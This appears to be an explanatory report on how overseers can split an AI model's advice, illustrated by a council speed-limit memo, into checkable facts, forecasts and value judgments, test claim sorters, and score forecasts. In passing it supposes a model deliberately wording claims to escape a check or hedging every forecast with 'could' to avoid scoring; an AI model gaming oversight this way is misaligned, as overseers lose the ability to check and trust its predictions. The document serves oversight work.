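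The first question is about evidence because a claim's tense can mislead. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2024) uses the statement that the United States is one of the hosts of the next football World Cup as an example of a checkable claim. The tournament was still to come, but the choice of hosts was already on record. Conversely, a claim about last month's collisions is like a forecast until the police publish the figures.

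Extra labels take more time and create more chances to disagree. When three annotators applied Goldin and colleagues' scheme to the same sentences, all three agreed on the date label 92 per cent of the time, but on the speaker's stance only 35 per cent of the time. Many sentences probably contained no date, so annotators could agree by leaving that field blank, which makes dates look easier to label than they are. Still, an overseer can have a few simple questions answered for every claim and have finer distinctions made only for claims that affect the decision.

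### Cases that don't fit neatly

Causal claims come in several forms that need different evidence. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposed format for recording a model's reasoning, borrows three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association says that two things occurred together, an intervention claim says what an action would do, and a counterfactual says what would have happened otherwise. "Collisions fell during the trial" is an association. "The trial caused the fall" is a counterfactual, because it implies that collisions would have stayed higher without the new limit. "Lower limits reduce collisions" is a general claim about interventions, so it covers future changes to limits as well as past ones. A checker who files all three under "cause" may accept evidence for the first as proof of the others. Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether their format improves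 decisions.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, go further and treat causal claims as a separate category. They used language models to break down podcast guests' arguments about AI risk into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. They separated causal claims because facts and forecasts describe states of the world, while causal claims describe how one state leads to another. This suited their purpose because the guests disagreed far more about causes than about current facts. For oversight, it is probably simpler to keep past causal claims among the checkable facts and note that checking them requires a comparison.

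A conditional forecast is still a forecast, but it has to keep its condition. "If the council extends the limit, collisions will be below 180 in 2027" becomes a different claim without its first half. Even with the condition, the forecast doesn't imply that extending the limit would affect collisions. They might fall below 180 anyway because of safer cars, and the forecast would then come true without supporting the recommendation.

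Statements about risk usually combine an estimate of the risk with a standard for how much is acceptable. William Lowrance, in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), defined a thing as safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. By that definition, "the trial streets are safe" contains a claim about how often people get hurt there and a judgment that this is rare enough. It may also include a forecast, since someone deciding whether to let a child cycle to school cares about next year's risk. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), which is about using language models to analyse software, gives "the verifier is safe" as an example of a claim too coarse to evaluate because it bundles several requirements. The remedy is to ask what the thing is safe from, for whom, and at what level of risk.

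"Success" is often easier to deal with than it looks. If the council announced before the trial that it wanted average speeds to fall by at least 2 mph, then "the trial met its target" is a checkable fact, and the value judgment lies in the choice of target. If nobody set a target, the model used its own standard, and its answer should include that standard. "Cruel" is harder because calling a system of fines cruel both describes what it does to people and condemns it, and no announced target separates the two.

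Forecasts are easiest to overlook in recommendations. One of ClaimBuster's non-factual examples is the statement that raising taxes is "the worst thing we could do in this economic climate". That is a value judgment, but anyone who says it presumably expects higher taxes to damage the economy. Someone who says "The council should extend the limit" similarly assumes that an extension would prevent injuries.

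Speakers also often leave value premises unstated. Koçak and colleagues found that 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises in their material were implicit, compared with about 5 per cent of the forecasts. Their models inferred implicit premises by assuming that each speaker meant to argue coherently, so the figure depends on how readily the models added missing premises. The podcast guests were also speaking aloud, and a model's written advice may state more of its premises, or fewer.

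### A procedure for splitting claims

The following procedure combines rules from several of these schemes, with additions for forecasts and values. A person or a model can follow it.

1. Rewrite the sentence so that it makes sense alone. Keep its dates, numbers, negations, conditions and hedges.
2. If the sentence reports what someone said, separate "they said it" from what they said.
3. Split the sentence wherever two parts could get different verdicts or would need different kinds of check.
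4. For each evaluative word, write down the facts it relies on and the standard it applies.
5. For each recommendation, write down the effects it assumes and the reason those effects would justify the action.
6. Mark every part as stated, implied or added by the sorter.
7. Label each part, and stop splitting when a further split would not change how anyone checks it.
8. Keep the original sentence, and record which parts depend on which.

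*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) uses a version of the third rule in a prompt that tells a model to split conjunctions when either part "could have a different support label". The prompt also tells the model to preserve dates and quantities but leave out hedges. Leaving out hedges may be harmless when the model is checking an answer against a document, but it would distort a forecast, because "probably" may be the only indication of how likely the event is.

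Here is the result for the four memo sentences that need splitting.

| Memo sentence | Part | Kind | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. The trial caused the fall in collisions | Injury collisions on the trial streets fell during the trial | Checkable fact | Implied |
| | Without the trial, there would have been more of them | Checkable fact | Stated |
| 5. The delay to drivers is a minor cost | The limit adds some number of minutes to a typical trip | Checkable fact | Implied |
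| | That delay matters little compared with the injuries prevented | Value judgment | Stated |
| 6. The trial was a success | The trial reduced speeds and collisions | Checkable fact | Implied |
| | Results like these, at this cost, are good enough to count as success | Value judgment | Stated |
| 7. The council should extend the limit | The council has the legal power to extend it | Checkable fact | Added |
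| | Extending it would lead to fewer injuries than leaving things as they are | Forecast | Added |
| | No other measure at the same price would prevent more injuries | Forecast | Added |
| | Preventing those injuries would justify the delay and expense | Value judgment | Added |
| | The council should extend the limit | Value judgment | Stated |

The memo never gives the number of minutes, so a reviewer has to ask for it before anyone can discuss whether the delay is minor. The claim of success loses much of its support if the causal claim fails. The recommendation needs a forecast that compares two futures, but the memo's forecast covers only one. The recommendation also stays in the table as a separate claim, because a reviewer could accept every premise and still think the conclusion doesn't follow.

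Splitting has turned four sentences into eleven parts, which is a lot of work for a short memo. *Agentic Interpretation* warns that claims can be too fine as well as too coarse, since near-duplicates multiply the work. Splitting can also give false reassurance if a pipeline reports that "seven of eleven claims passed". An overseer should treat a mixed claim as confirmed only if every part it depends on has passed the appropriate check.

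Different people can split the same sentence into different claims. When Goldin and colleagues gave 100 sentences to three annotators, all three identified the same set of claims in only 65. Koçak and colleagues report a more encouraging result, in which two reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted. But those reviewers were judging finished work, and accepting someone else's reasonable split is easier than producing the same one independently.

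The parts the sorter adds need the most care, because they may attribute to the model an argument it never made. Chang and Chang's format distinguishes premises the source stated, those it supplied when asked, and those the evaluator reconstructed. It also records how much of the argument the evaluator had to fill in. When the model is available, the sorter can ask it which forecast and which value premise its claim relied on. The answer may be an after-the-fact justification, but it at least gives the reviewer something definite to examine.

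### Can facts and values be separated at all?

Some philosophers would object to the fourth step, which assumes that a sorter can divide an evaluative word into facts and a standard. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as brutality and courage "thick". Whether they apply depends on the facts, so you can be wrong about whether an act was brutal, but they also give people reasons to act. Williams doubted that someone who didn't share the outlook behind a thick concept could always learn to apply it correctly to new cases, as they could if it were just a neutral description with approval or disapproval attached.

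Hilary Putnam made a related argument in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), with "cruel" as a main example. A historian can explain rebellions by citing a ruler's cruelty, and a parent can criticize a teacher as cruel. The word has the same meaning in both cases. Putnam concluded that language can't be divided into a factual part and an evaluative part.

Another version of the objection applies even to claims with no evaluative words. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

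Suppose a checker concludes that there is an 85 per cent chance that the trial caused the fall in collisions. Whether to mark the claim "supported" depends partly on whether it would be worse to spend money on a useless limit or to abandon one that prevents injuries. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this answer, and pointed out that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim about how likely the evidence makes the hypothesis.

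In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that such choices arise well before researchers reach a conclusion. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times counted different numbers of tumours. An expert judging a borderline slide must risk either a false alarm or a missed cancer. The town's count of 212 collisions could involve similar choices, such as whether a bruise qualifies as an injury.

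These arguments show that an overseer can't treat "checkable fact" as a guarantee that nobody's values influenced the claim or the verdict on it. But the labels can still show what kind of check a claim needs, and the boundary doesn't have to be sharp for that. Day and night are useful categories even though nobody can say exactly when dusk ends. Two people with opposite views about speed limits can check the figure 212 against the same records and agree on whether the memo copied it correctly. Putnam accepted that distinguishing ethical judgments from other kinds can be useful in some contexts. He rejected the idea that the distinction is absolute and that value judgments are therefore beyond rational discussion.

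The objections suggest two practical changes. For a word like "cruel", the sorter should list the facts the speaker seems to rely on, without presenting them as the word's full meaning, and send them to the reviewer with the original sentence. For a disputed factual claim, the pipeline should report the strength of the evidence separately from the threshold for calling the claim "supported", so that the council can object to the threshold.

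Douglas's later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), offers a useful test for that threshold. Values may legitimately affect how much evidence someone demands, but they should not serve as evidence. A checker may insist on a strong study because the extension is expensive, but should not treat the benefit of safer streets as evidence that the trial worked.

### A dispute about human fact-checkers

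Professional fact-checkers face the same problem, and researchers disagree about how well they handle it. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler accused American fact-checkers of ruling on claims that nobody could check. The paper gives examples of fact-checkers rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events had happened, and treating a statement of several facts as a single fact. Uscinski and Butler argued that fact-checkers wrongly assume political facts are unambiguous and that anyone who disputes them must therefore be lying.

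Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had generalised about the whole profession from examples, some of which came from outlets that did not fact-check regularly or consistently. She also objected that they had not counted how often the alleged errors occurred. Her own study found that the main fact-checking organisations reached highly consistent verdicts when they checked the same claims.

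Amazeen is right that a collection of bad examples cannot show how common a problem is. But consistency among fact-checkers doesn't show that they should be rating predictions, because several of them could make the same mistake of rating a forecast "false". A better test would be to take a random sample of published verdicts, split each statement into parts, and count how many verdicts depended on a forecast or a value judgment.

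Full Fact's choices suggest that whether a prediction can usefully be fact-checked depends on the wording of the verdict. Its fact-checkers wanted predictions to count as claims, and its standard example is a prediction attributed to a research institute. A fact-checker can legitimately report that the institute never made that prediction, or that the prediction relies on an outdated figure. But if the verdict is just "false", readers can't tell whether the fact-checker is rejecting the attribution, the evidence or the prediction itself.

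## How accurately people and models sort claims

After a pipeline splits an answer into claims, a person, a model or a simple rule sorts each claim by kind. Researchers have mostly tested sorting as a choice between two options, such as fact and opinion. Untrained people are only moderately good at this. Models do well on some texts, but a model can score well overall and still do very poorly on forecasts.

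### How well the public tells facts from opinions

The best-known test of ordinary people is Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, a survey of 5,035 US adults in early 2018. Participants read five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements. One factual statement was that Barack Obama was born in the United States, and one opinion was "Democracy is the greatest form of government". Participants classified each statement as "factual", whether or not they thought it was accurate, or as "opinion", whether or not they agreed with it.

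A majority correctly classified at least three of the five statements in each set. That is a low standard, because random guessing would meet it half the time for either set. Among people with high political awareness, 36 per cent classified all five factual statements correctly, compared with 17 per cent of those with low awareness. Random guessing would achieve this only about 3 per cent of the time. However, someone who called every statement factual would also get all five right, while getting every opinion wrong. Accuracy on one kind of claim is therefore hard to interpret without knowing accuracy on the others.

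Participants also tended to classify a statement as factual when it suited their side. Among Democrats, 89 per cent classified the statement about Obama's birthplace as factual, compared with 63 per cent of Republicans. The figures were 37 and 17 per cent for the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy".

In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) tried to measure how much of the error came from partisanship. They used a 2019 survey by the polling company YouGov, with 2,500 respondents according to their appendix. The survey repeated Pew's ten clear-cut statements and added two more. Respondents classified an average of 59.9 per cent of the statements correctly, and 45.7 per cent of respondents did no better than chance.

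Mettler and Mondak then rescaled the results so that guessing scored 0 and perfect answers scored 100. The average was 26.9. They attributed 28.5 points of the shortfall to partisan bias and 44.6 to other errors, which they think were mostly guesses. People with more education and political knowledge made fewer of the other errors but about as many partisan ones. An overseer should therefore expect even well-informed reviewers to make partisan errors on political claims, and could have people with different politics label the same claims.

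One added statement, that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old, matters more for oversight than the averages do. It is a factual claim, though a false one, and only 26 per cent of respondents classified it as factual. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the rest thought the claim was wrong but that people were entitled to their opinion. Pew could not have found this effect, because all five of its factual statements were true. It did find that people who mistook a factual statement for an opinion usually disagreed with it.

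If reviewers behave the same way, they will tend to misclassify the claims that most need checking. A councillor who doubts that the town had 212 injury collisions might label the figure an opinion, and then nobody would compare it with the police records.

The surveys provide little evidence about how people sort forecasts. One of Pew's borderline statements was that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans "would not reduce terrorism in the U.S.", which Mettler and Mondak describe as predictive. Most of Pew's participants called it an opinion, but they had only two options, and neither fit well.

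Some partisan answers are also insincere. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair ran four survey experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. They suspected that some people call a statement "opinion" just to signal that they dislike it, so they asked some participants whether they agreed with each statement, or thought it accurate, before asking them to classify it. They estimated that insincere answers had inflated the gap between political opponents by 50 to 60 per cent in the United States and about 30 per cent in Israel.

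The extra question did not make people more accurate overall. Some who had known the right answer now gave it, but others who had been right only by accident now gave the wrong answer they believed. A labelling form could still include the question, since it adds little work and reduces bias, but reviewers also need training.

Training seems to help annotators agree. Metropolitansky and Larson measured agreement among three annotators who marked which chatbot sentences contained factual claims. On the first nine answers, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44. They discussed their disagreements and reached 0.54 on the next nine, then 0.72 on the remaining 378. Both annotators of a sentence were highly confident 82 per cent of the time, and in those cases alpha was 0.86. These annotators were specialists making a two-way choice, so sorting claims into three kinds would probably be harder. But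 the results suggest that an overseer should hold practice rounds and ask annotators how sure they are, so that the team can discuss the doubtful cases.

### Early classifiers and the trouble with predictions

Full Fact's sentences from British political television provide one of the few results for forecasts as a separate category. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the 4,080 sentences with a majority label. They measured its precision (the share of sentences given a label that belong in that category) and its recall (the share of sentences in a category that the classifier finds). These are the usual definitions, but VeriScore defines recall differently. F1 combines precision and recall with the same formula as VeriScore's combined score, so it is high only if both are high.

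| Category | Sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | 2,235 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Other type of claim | 952 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Quantity in the past or present | 403 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Prediction | 181 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Personal experience | 124 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Correlation or causation | 107 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Current laws or rules | 78 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

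The classifier found about 49 of the 181 predictions. It did much better on quantities, partly because numbers make them easy to spot and partly because it had more than twice as many training examples. It missed even more of the causal claims, such as "The trial caused the fall in collisions" in the council's memo.

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues also tested a version that only separated claims from non-claims. Its F1 of 0.83 doesn't show how badly the seven-way version did on predictions. Even the seven-way results are probably better than a live pipeline would achieve, because the researchers dropped about a third of the original 6,304 sentences, including those on which annotators could not reach a majority, which a live pipeline would also have to sort.

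These figures are from 2018, and a current language model would almost certainly find more than 27 per cent of predictions. They are still a good reason to ask for results by category, because any classifier can do badly on a rare category with little effect on its overall score.

Cao, Ash and Chen (2020), in *Automated fact-value distinction in court opinions*, tested a distinction closer to the one between facts and values. To label a large number of paragraphs from American court opinions, they used the judges' section headings. A paragraph under "factual background" counted as fact and one under "discussion" counted as value, which here mostly means legal reasoning. They first tried having law students label individual sentences, but this was too expensive, and the students often couldn't say with confidence that a sentence was purely fact or purely value.

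The best method had an F1 of about 77 out of 100 for facts and 78 for values, on a sample with equal numbers of factual and value paragraphs. It scored each word by how much more often the word appeared in value paragraphs than in factual ones, then added up the scores. A more complex method that also used grammar had F1s of about 73 and 75.

Methods that relied mainly on words misclassified one factual paragraph about making computer chips, probably because it contained a long legal citation. The grammatical method misclassified a paragraph reporting that a father had "denied" one thing and "asserted" another, because judges use similar constructions when they give their own views. A sorter could make the same mistake with "residents said the limit was unfair", which is a checkable fact about what residents said.

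Cao and colleagues warn that their results probably don't extend beyond legal language. Their labels, which come from section headings, are also rough because a judge's factual section can contain value statements. Some of the classifiers' apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

### Sorting sentences in chatbot answers

Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison is more relevant to oversight because it used answers from an AI chatbot. They ran six methods with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared the results with the human labels. Two of the methods, AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT, only classify sentences. The other four, Claimify, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, extract claims, so the researchers counted a sentence as factual if the method extracted anything from it.

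| Method | Accuracy | Factual sentences it found | Other sentences it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 91.8% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| AFaCTA | 81.6% | 94.5% | 59.8% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 81.5% | 96.1% | 56.5% |
| VeriScore | 79.0% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 65.0% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 63.7% | 99.6% | 2.7% |

Since 63 per cent of the sentences contained a factual claim, a rule that called every sentence factual would have scored 63 per cent. SAFE and DnD barely beat that rule because they extract something from almost every sentence. VeriScore almost never extracts a claim from a sentence that has no factual claim, but it missed about a third of the sentences that had one.

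An overseer might search the sentences these tools reject for forecasts and value judgments. About 36 per cent of the sentences that VeriScore rejected contained a factual claim, compared with about 10 per cent for Claimify. A reviewer working through VeriScore's rejects would therefore spend a lot of time on ordinary facts, but would also catch factual claims that VeriScore had missed.

Claimify had some advantages in this test. The people who designed it also wrote the annotators' guidelines, and one of them was an annotator and settled the disagreements. VeriScore defines a verifiable claim more narrowly, which accounts for some of its misses. Claimify also looks weaker in a finer-grained test, in which a language model divided each sentence into pieces of information. About a third of the pieces Claimify left out were verifiable.

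The 91.8 per cent score measures how well a method separates checkable content from everything else, so a method could score 100 per cent without distinguishing forecasts from recommendations. Factcheck-GPT has a separate label for opinions, but the comparison counted it as "not factual".

### Subjective and objective sentences

CheckThat!, an annual contest for fact-checking software, has included a related task. *The CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (2025) asked teams to decide whether sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. Slides from the CheckThat! Lab (2025) suggest that a fact-checker could discard subjective sentences that are pure opinion and extract an objective version of those that contain a fact.

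Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) report the CheckThat! 2025 contest results and their own entry in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*. The contest scored teams by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The winning teams scored 0.85 in German and 0.81 in English but only 0.51 in Greek, for which they had no training sentences.

Elbouanani and colleagues' preliminary experiments show how much a model's score depends on its prompt. They gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, the same English sentences with different prompts. A one-line instruction scored 0.54, a prompt based on the annotation guidelines scored 0.66, and adding six labelled examples raised the score to 0.76. Doubling the number of examples made no difference. They also had one copy of the model argue that a sentence was subjective, another argue that it was objective, and a third decide. This method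 scored 0.77, which is hardly enough of an improvement to justify running three copies.

The names of the labels also affected accuracy. With a yes-or-no question about whether a sentence was subjective, the model found 70 per cent of the subjective sentences. With a choice between "Category 1" and "Category 2", it found 47 per cent, though a larger share of the sentences it classed as subjective were correct. An overseer who changes the wording of a sorter's prompt should therefore test the sorter again.

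Labelling mistakes can also cause a low score. In preliminary tests on the 2025 Arabic data, Elbouanani and colleagues scored no higher than 0.55 with any method, although a similar approach had scored 0.84 on the 2023 data. They found apparent mistakes in the newer labels. For instance, one annotator had marked an announcement of a live World Cup broadcast as subjective. When a native speaker on the team relabelled a small sample, the score rose to 0.65.

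The 2025 contest is the latest to include this task. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks for 2026, which are finding the scientific papers behind social media posts, checking claims about numbers and dates, and writing fact-checking articles. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a news-checking tool that still uses an older classifier, trained on the 2023 contest data, to highlight subjective sentences. The classifier has an F1 of 0.78 in English, and users can adjust how confident it must be before the tool highlights a sentence.

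These two-way tests classify forecasts differently. In their detailed prompt, Elbouanani and colleagues tell the model to label predictions as subjective. Under Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines, speculation about the future contains no factual claim. Cao and colleagues define factual statements as describing what was, is or will be the case, which would include forecasts. A sorter could therefore correctly label the memo's forecast of fewer than 180 collisions "subjective", "unverifiable" or "factual", depending on the test.

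None of these tests measures how well a sorter separates facts, forecasts and value judgments in a model's output, so an overseer who needs all three labels can't use their accuracy figures. Full Fact's test has a category for predictions but none for values, and it uses television subtitles. Metropolitansky and Larson used chatbot answers but only two labels.

### Fact-checking is harder for claims worded as facts

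A claim correctly labelled as a checkable fact can still be hard to check. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge 61,514 claims in 30 languages as true or false. Professional fact-checkers had already given a verdict on each claim. The models had no search results and could decline to answer.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 to label whether each claim was stated as a fact or expressed as an opinion. It put about 60 per cent in the opinion group. The researchers had tried to remove unverifiable claims, so these were not pure value judgments. All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on those expressed as opinions.

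| Model | Accuracy on claims stated as facts | Accuracy on claims expressed as opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% |

Saju and colleagues suggest that the models rely on tone and plausibility, which are weaker clues when a claim is worded as a plain fact. That may be right, but the two groups contained different claims, and those stated as facts may have been harder to judge. A regression for GPT-3.5 still showed a large gap after adjusting for each claim's age, language and original verdict, but it could not rule out other differences, such as how obscure the claims were. A better test would word the same claim both ways, and Saju and colleagues recommend experiments on the question. The models are also old, and a pipeline with a search engine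 would probably do better on both groups.

The study's validation sample was too small to establish GPT-3.5's error rate precisely. The researchers reviewed 50 of its labels and agreed with 48 (96 per cent), but the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. At the upper end, more than 8,000 of the claims would be mislabelled.

### Building a labelled sample

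An overseer should test a sorter on the kind of text it will actually see. A council that uses a model for policy advice should test the sorter on claims from memos like the one about the speed limit, not on news sentences or court opinions. The sample should include bullet points with their introductions, because the introduction can determine the kind of claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a list item that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be a recommendation or a description of something a company has already done.

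At least two people should independently label every claim in the sample without seeing the sorter's answer, because reviewers who see a label first may accept it too readily. The sample should include some false factual claims, given what happened with the age of the Earth. The overseer should keep the claims on which people disagree and report the sorter's results on them separately. Dropping them makes the sorter look better than it is, and forcing a label on them can penalise it for a reasonable answer.

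The sample must come from all the claims, including those the sorter did not label as forecasts. Checking only the claims labelled "forecast" shows how many of those labels are right, but not how many forecasts the sorter missed.

The rarest kind of claim determines how large the sample must be. If 15 per cent of claims are forecasts, a random sample of 400 will contain about 60. If the sorter finds 54 of them, or 90 per cent, its true recall plausibly lies between roughly 80 and 95 per cent. With 200 forecasts, the range narrows to about 85 to 93 per cent, but a random sample would need more than 1,300 claims to include that many.

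### A table of errors by category

In the table below, a hypothetical sorter labels an invented sample of 1,000 claims, of which 600 are checkable facts, 150 are forecasts and 250 are value judgments. The sorter finds 27 per cent of the forecasts, as Full Fact's classifier did. The rows show each claim's true type, and the columns show the sorter's labels.

| True kind | Labelled fact | Labelled forecast | Labelled judgment | Total |
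|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | 570 | 12 | 18 | 600 |
| Forecast | 45 | 40 | 65 | 150 |
| Value judgment | 30 | 15 | 205 | 250 |

The sorter labels 815 of the 1,000 claims correctly, an accuracy of 81.5 per cent, but it misses 110 of the 150 forecasts. A sorter that never used the "forecast" label could still score 85 per cent by getting every other claim right.

If recall on forecasts rose to 90 per cent, the sorter would miss only 15 of the 150. Overall accuracy would rise to 91 per cent if the other two rows stayed the same, but that rise wouldn't show that missed forecasts had fallen by 86 per cent.

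Recall matters even more when an answer contains several forecasts. Suppose a memo contains three, and the sorter finds each independently of the others. A sorter with 90 per cent recall would find all three about 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for a sorter with 27 per cent recall.

### Which errors cost most

A labelling error does little harm if the next person to handle the claim will notice it. Someone who receives a claim labelled as a forecast will try to write a rule for deciding its outcome. If the claim is "the town recorded 212 injury collisions in 2025", they will see that the outcome is already known. If it is "the council should extend the limit", they won't be able to write a rule. Either claim can go back for relabelling with a few minutes' delay. The 12 facts and 15 judgments labelled as forecasts in the table are errors of this kind.

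The 18 facts labelled as judgments are more dangerous. A reviewer may discuss whether the reasoning is sensible without looking up the number, so a false figure or an invented reference could pass review. People also seem prone to this error with claims they disbelieve.

The 30 judgments labelled as facts can do harm in a different way, because a fact-checker may mark them "supported" based on other people's opinions. The same could happen to the 45 forecasts labelled as facts if other people have made the same predictions.

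The 65 forecasts labelled as judgments will get some scrutiny, because a reviewer can ask what they are based on, but nobody will record them and compare them with the outcomes. One mislabelled forecast may not matter much, but if most are mislabelled this way, the overseer can't tell whether the model's predictions are any good. The few that do get scored may also be those most obviously worded as forecasts.

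The right balance also depends on how much work false alarms create. Suppose that making the sorter apply the "forecast" label more readily would find the extra 95 forecasts but also wrongly flag 200 other claims. If a reviewer needs two minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the change would add less than seven hours of work, or about four minutes for each extra forecast. That is probably worth it for advice on public spending, but probably not for a chatbot's restaurant tips.

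These counts weight all claims equally, even though missing the forecast about collisions in 2027 could change the council's decision and missing a remark that the weather may be wet next week would not. An overseer should report errors separately for the claims that a recommendation depends on.

### Testing with reworded claims

A sorter can do well on a sample by learning superficial cues, such as "will" for forecasts and "should" for judgments. Cao and colleagues built their grammatical method partly on the observation that value statements often contain words like "should" and "must". But "the road surface should last until 2030" is a forecast even though it contains "should", and "extending the limit is the right choice" is a judgment that contains neither word.

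To test for this, the overseer can take a few dozen claims of each kind and reword each one several ways without changing its kind. The sorter should give every version of a claim the same label. The memo's forecast could become "an extension would bring the 2027 count under 180" or "with an extension, expect fewer than 180 collisions in 2027". "The police expect fewer than 180" is not a fair rewording, because it adds a checkable claim about the police.

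The overseer also needs pairs of claims in which a small change in wording does change the kind of claim. "The limit cut average speeds by 3 mph" is a checkable fact, while "the limit will cut average speeds by 3 mph" is a forecast. A sorter that labels everything a fact would pass the first test perfectly but fail this one.

For each kind, the overseer should report how often the label stayed the same when it should have, and how often it changed when it should have. A person should read every reworded claim first, since a model may drop a word like "probably" when rephrasing. These tests cover ordinary variation in wording, and a model that deliberately words its claims to escape a check is a harder problem. The overseer should repeat the tests and the labelled sample whenever the sorter's model or prompt changes or the pipeline starts receiving a new type of text.

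## Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known

An overseer can write down the council memo's forecast for 2027 now and score it when the police publish the figures. This takes six steps:

1. Find the forecast in the text.
2. Fix the event, the date and the source that will decide the outcome.
3. Obtain a probability.
4. Store the forecast before anyone knows the outcome.
5. Resolve it, by deciding under the agreed rules whether it came true.
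6. Score the probability against the outcome.

The arithmetic at the end is easy. Most of the work goes into wording the forecast and deciding whether it came true.

### Turning the memo's sentence into a question

"If the council extends the limit, collisions will be below 180 in 2027" leaves a lot open. Readers could disagree about whether adding two streets counts as an extension, or which figure to use if the police revise their total. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* includes instructions for a model that writes forecasting questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tells the model to state the exact conditions for judging the outcome, the date and source, and how precise the answer must be. For the memo, the record might look like this:

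- **Question:** Will the town have fewer than 180 injury collisions in calendar year 2027?
- **Condition:** By the end of 2026, the council has applied the 20 mph limit to every residential street, and it keeps the limit in force throughout 2027.
- **Source:** The first annual total that the police publish in 2028, ignoring later revisions.
- **Borderline case:** A count of exactly 180 resolves as "no".
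- **Void if:** The council does not meet the condition, or the police change their definition of an injury collision.

The memo contains few of these details. A prompt in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) instructs a model to reject or rephrase poorly worded questions without adding information. That protects the original meaning, but the memo's forecast can't be resolved without additions. The overseer should label these and show the model the finished question before asking for a probability. Otherwise the model may be scored on a different claim from the one it made.

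A yes-or-no forecast also gets the same score whether the count is 181 or 260. If the size of the miss matters, the overseer can ask for the probabilities that the count will fall below 160, 180 and 200, and score all three.

The record should include the original sentence and its context, the question, the probability, the date, the model's version and prompt, and whether the model could search the web. Nobody should be able to edit it afterwards.

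### When the text says "likely" or "could"

The memo gives no probability. Most prose expresses likelihood only in words, which readers may misunderstand. In 1961, US military planners thought the proposed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30 per cent chance of success. The written advice to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", and Kennedy took it as encouraging.

If the model is still available, the overseer can ask it for a probability in the same conversation. The answer may differ from what the memo conveyed, because the question can prompt more careful reasoning than the model did when writing it. A newer version of the model, or one given later news, would be making a new forecast.

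Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs its own AI forecasting bots in tournaments. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, the standard prompt has the model describe what will happen if nothing changes, and a scenario for each outcome, before giving a probability. The bot answers five times and submits a combination of the answers. This is a sensible way to get an accurate forecast, but it reveals less about the forecast that the council read. An overseer who wants both should ask the plain question before using a prompt like this.

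If the model is no longer available, people can estimate what probability the text conveys, but there is reason to be cautious about their estimates. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* discusses a study in which readers translated intelligence reports into probabilities, and points out that their probabilities were strongly correlated with their own forecasts. The reports may have persuaded the readers, or the readers may have presented their own opinions as the reports' meaning.

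Another option is to assign each word a probability in advance, such as 75 per cent for "likely". This is harder for "could" and "might", because "collisions could fall below 180" is compatible with almost any probability. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that about 16 per cent of the unconditional ones used words too vague to convert into numbers. They left these out of the main analysis, then counted each as 50 per cent in a separate check. An overseer should also report how many forecasts went unscored, because a model could avoid being scored by using "could" in every forecast.

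The probability that readers take from the text is worth storing alongside the one the model gives when asked. If readers understand "will be below 180" as a 97 per cent chance and the model gives 80 per cent, the memo was worded too confidently, whatever the outcome in 2027.

### Two ways to score a probability

Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two scores are in common use, and lower is better for both as written here:

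- **Brier score:** (p − o)²
- **Logarithmic score:** −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

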